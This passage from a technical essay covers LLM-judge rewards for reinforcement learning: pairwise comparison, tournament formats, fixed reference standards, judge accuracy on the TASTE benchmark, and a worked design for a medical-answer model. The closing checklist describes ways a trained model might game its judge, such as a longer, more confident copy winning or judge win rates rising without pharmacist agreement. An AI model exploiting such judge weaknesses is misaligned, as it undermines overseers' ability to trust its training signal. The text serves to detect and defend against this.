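In *Open Rubric System* (February 2026), Jia, Yang and colleagues report a test that depends less on pooling, because it compares each answer with only one other, in both orders. They trained the same model on the same data, once with each of three rewards. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 when a language-model judge scored answers separately and 71.3 when the judge compared them.

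Comparing outputs instead of scoring them separately raised results by 5.0 points on JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well models judge writing, and by 2.8 points on IFScale, which tests how well they follow many instructions at once. The gain was only 0.3 points on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, and the result fell by 0.4 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. Both studies support comparison, but the size of the benefit depends on the task.

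How the judge compares answers may also matter. Jia and colleagues have the judge list the differences between two answers before it chooses criteria and gives a verdict. Skipping that list lowered accuracy by about 2 points on two benchmarks of human preferences. Listing the differences presumably makes it easier for the judge to identify which ones matter.

### Tournaments and their cost

Comparing every pair takes much more computation as groups grow. Eight answers form 28 pairs, 16 form 120 and 64 form 2,016. Shen and colleagues' method made 112 judge calls per group of eight because it asked about each criterion separately for every pair, while the usual scoring methods made eight.

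Asking about all the criteria in one call cut the number to 28 and the total from 2.00 billion tokens to 0.52 billion, while the average result fell only from 63.02 to 62.23. This version still used about seven times as many tokens as separate scoring (0.07 billion). Judging can also take a large share of training time. In Jia and colleagues' main run, it took 45% of the time in each step, compared with 33% for writing the answers, even though they compared each answer with only one other.

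Zhang and colleagues tested whether tournaments could rank answers with fewer comparisons. They trained Qwen3-8B, using groups of eight answers, to plan trips with maps, timetables and other tools. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers from strong proprietary models.

| Tournament | Comparisons per group of eight | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
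| Swiss system | about 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The anchor is the answer the model writes when it always picks the most probable next word. Comparing every other answer with the anchor takes little compute, but it gives little information about the order of two answers that both lose to it. Single elimination removes one of the two best answers in the first round if they meet there.

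The seeded version combines the two. The judge compares seven answers with the anchor to rank them roughly, then compares the strongest with the weakest, the second strongest with the second weakest, and so on. The winners advance, and average scores from earlier matches rank the answers eliminated in the same round. This takes 2N - 2 comparisons for N answers, so doubling the group roughly doubles the number of comparisons instead of quadrupling it.

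The seeded tournament did almost as well as comparing every pair, which suggests that a developer can skip many comparisons without losing much. But with 250 test prompts, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't establish the order of the better formats.

With groups of 16, the seeded tournament raised the win rate to 41.8%, while ordinary GRPO with separate scores reached only 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. The judge saw the model's reasoning and tool use when it compared answers but only the final answers when it scored them, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of comparison alone. One of the two judges that measured the win rates had also supplied the training reward, though the judges agreed with people on 73.9% of cases.

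### Adding a level to the reward

Ranking a group of answers doesn't show whether any of them is good. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a model wrote eight love poems. The best got an advantage of 1.40 and the worst got -1.33. Every poem had also earned a point for being in the right format, but subtracting the mean removed that point. If all eight poems had been bad, the best of them would still have had a positive advantage.

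An anchor from the model's own answers doesn't solve this, because it changes as the model changes. Zhang and colleagues use such an anchor, as do Jia and colleagues, who pick a random answer from the group. Beating it 60% of the time can mean something different at the end of training than at the start. A fixed reference, like the stronger model's report in *QUEST*, keeps the standard the same throughout.

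GRPO still discards the overall level of the rewards when it calculates the update, so rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. A fixed reference is therefore more useful for decisions outside the update, such as whether to keep an output as a training example or release the model. Xie and colleagues used theirs this way in an earlier stage of training, when they kept only reports that scored at least 0.475 as examples to imitate.

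The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, compares AI agents' work with that of human professionals. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. At the time, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

The percentages measure the agents against the professional's work, so they are easier to interpret than Elo ratings, which only compare the agents with each other. But even the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, so the index could hardly separate the weaker agents. Wins and losses were useless in *QUEST* for the same reason.

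Some requirements don't need a reference at all. Jia and colleagues add checks that each answer passes or fails on its own:

reward = comparison with the anchor + γ × (checks passed - checks failed)

The comparison ranges from -2 to 2, and γ sets how much the checks count. Suppose γ is 1 and the prompt sets a word limit. An answer that beats the anchor by 0.8 but exceeds the limit gets 0.8 - 1 = -0.2. Another that loses to the anchor by 0.2 but stays within the limit gets -0.2 + 1 = 0.8, so it ranks higher. But if every answer in the group exceeds the limit, they all get the same penalty, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The developer has to handle such groups separately.

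### The limit of the judge's skill

A better format or a fixed reference doesn't help if the judge can't tell which output is better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with proposals for AI safety research, whose quality no program can check. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

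Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the researcher's favorite in 60% of pairs. The other models didn't clearly do better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would be right on 77% of pairs. Because there were so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Comparing proposals was barely more accurate than scoring them separately, which led Fable 5 to the right choice in 58% of pairs. Longer reasoning helped more, since the model's accuracy at the lowest effort was only 48% with comparisons and 46% with scores. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

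Models did worse on pairs written for the same prompt, the kind GRPO uses. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts. If that figure and its overall accuracy of 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs. Models often preferred the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The sample is tiny, but a judge that is wrong more than half the time would train a model in the wrong direction.

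The human estimate is also uncertain. The researchers got 77% by comparing scores that could come from different people, so differences in how harshly people score may have lowered it. When they used only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. This matches the schedule, which allotted 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals. The labels may therefore reflect first impressions more than considered judgments. The benchmark also includes only pairs with a large gap in scores, so the 77% probably overstates how often experts would agree on pairs with closer scores.

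Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the proposals, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

More comparisons can make up for a weak judge only if its errors are independent. Even then, a judge that is right 60% of the time needs about ten times as many comparisons as one that is right 77% of the time to identify the better output with the same confidence.

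### A worked oversight design

Suppose a developer is training a model to answer patients' questions about medicines, and the model writes, say, eight answers to each question. Pharmacists decide in advance how serious each kind of failure is.

| Question about the answers | Method | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Could the dose cause serious harm? | Threshold, for each answer alone | -10 if so |
| Does it omit a dangerous drug interaction? | Threshold, for each answer alone | -10 if so |
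| Do the cited sources support its claims? | Threshold, for each answer alone | -2 if fewer than 90% do |
| Which answer is clearer and better suited to this patient? | Comparison | Share of comparisons won, from 0 to 1 |

The judge compares only answers that pass every threshold. It writes notes on each answer before seeing the other, as Jeong and colleagues recommend, then compares them in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, each answer gets half a win.

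The developer subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose one answer gives a dangerous dose and the other seven pass. The dangerous answer gets -10 and the others average 0.5, so the group's mean is about -0.81 and the dangerous answer is 9.19 below it. In a group where all eight pass, the worst answer can be at most 0.5 below the mean, so the dangerous dose counts about 18 times as much as the worst style. Dividing by the standard deviation would reduce that to less than twice. Large penalties can make training unstable, though, so the developer should also try smaller ones.

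If all eight answers give a dangerous dose, the penalties cancel. The developer should leave that group out and train the model on a pharmacist's answer to the question instead.

Before release, the model has to meet a fixed standard. Pharmacists check its answers to 3,000 new questions for dangerous errors. If they find none, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, assuming they would have noticed any. On another 200 questions, which the developer never uses for training, pharmacists compare the model's answers with answers their colleagues wrote, without knowing which is which. The developer might require the model's answer to be at least as good as the colleague's on half the questions.

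During training, the developer also runs regular checks on the judge:

| Check | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers in both orders | The share of conflicting verdicts keeps rising | Have pharmacists examine the conflicting pairs |
| Compare an answer with a longer, more confident copy that has the same facts | The copy usually wins | Correct the judge before training continues |
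| Put a dangerous dose into a good answer | The answer still passes | Have pharmacists check doses until the threshold works |
| Have pharmacists judge 200 recent pairs | They agree with the judge much less than with each other | Pause training on comparisons |
| Compare the model with the fixed answers, using both the judge and pharmacists | The judge's win rate for the model rises but the pharmacists' doesn't | Return to an earlier version and change the judge |

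Conflicting verdicts can mean that two answers are about equally good or that the judge can't detect the difference. In Jia and colleagues' training run, the share of pairs the judge couldn't separate rose from about 30% to 45%, compared with at most about 20% on public benchmarks with the same judge. Answers from one model are more alike than answers from several, and they may become even more alike during training. If pharmacists can't separate the conflicting pairs either, the model has little left to learn from comparing them, and the developer can move on to harder questions. If pharmacists see clear differences that the judge misses, they should take over those comparisons until the developer finds a better judge.
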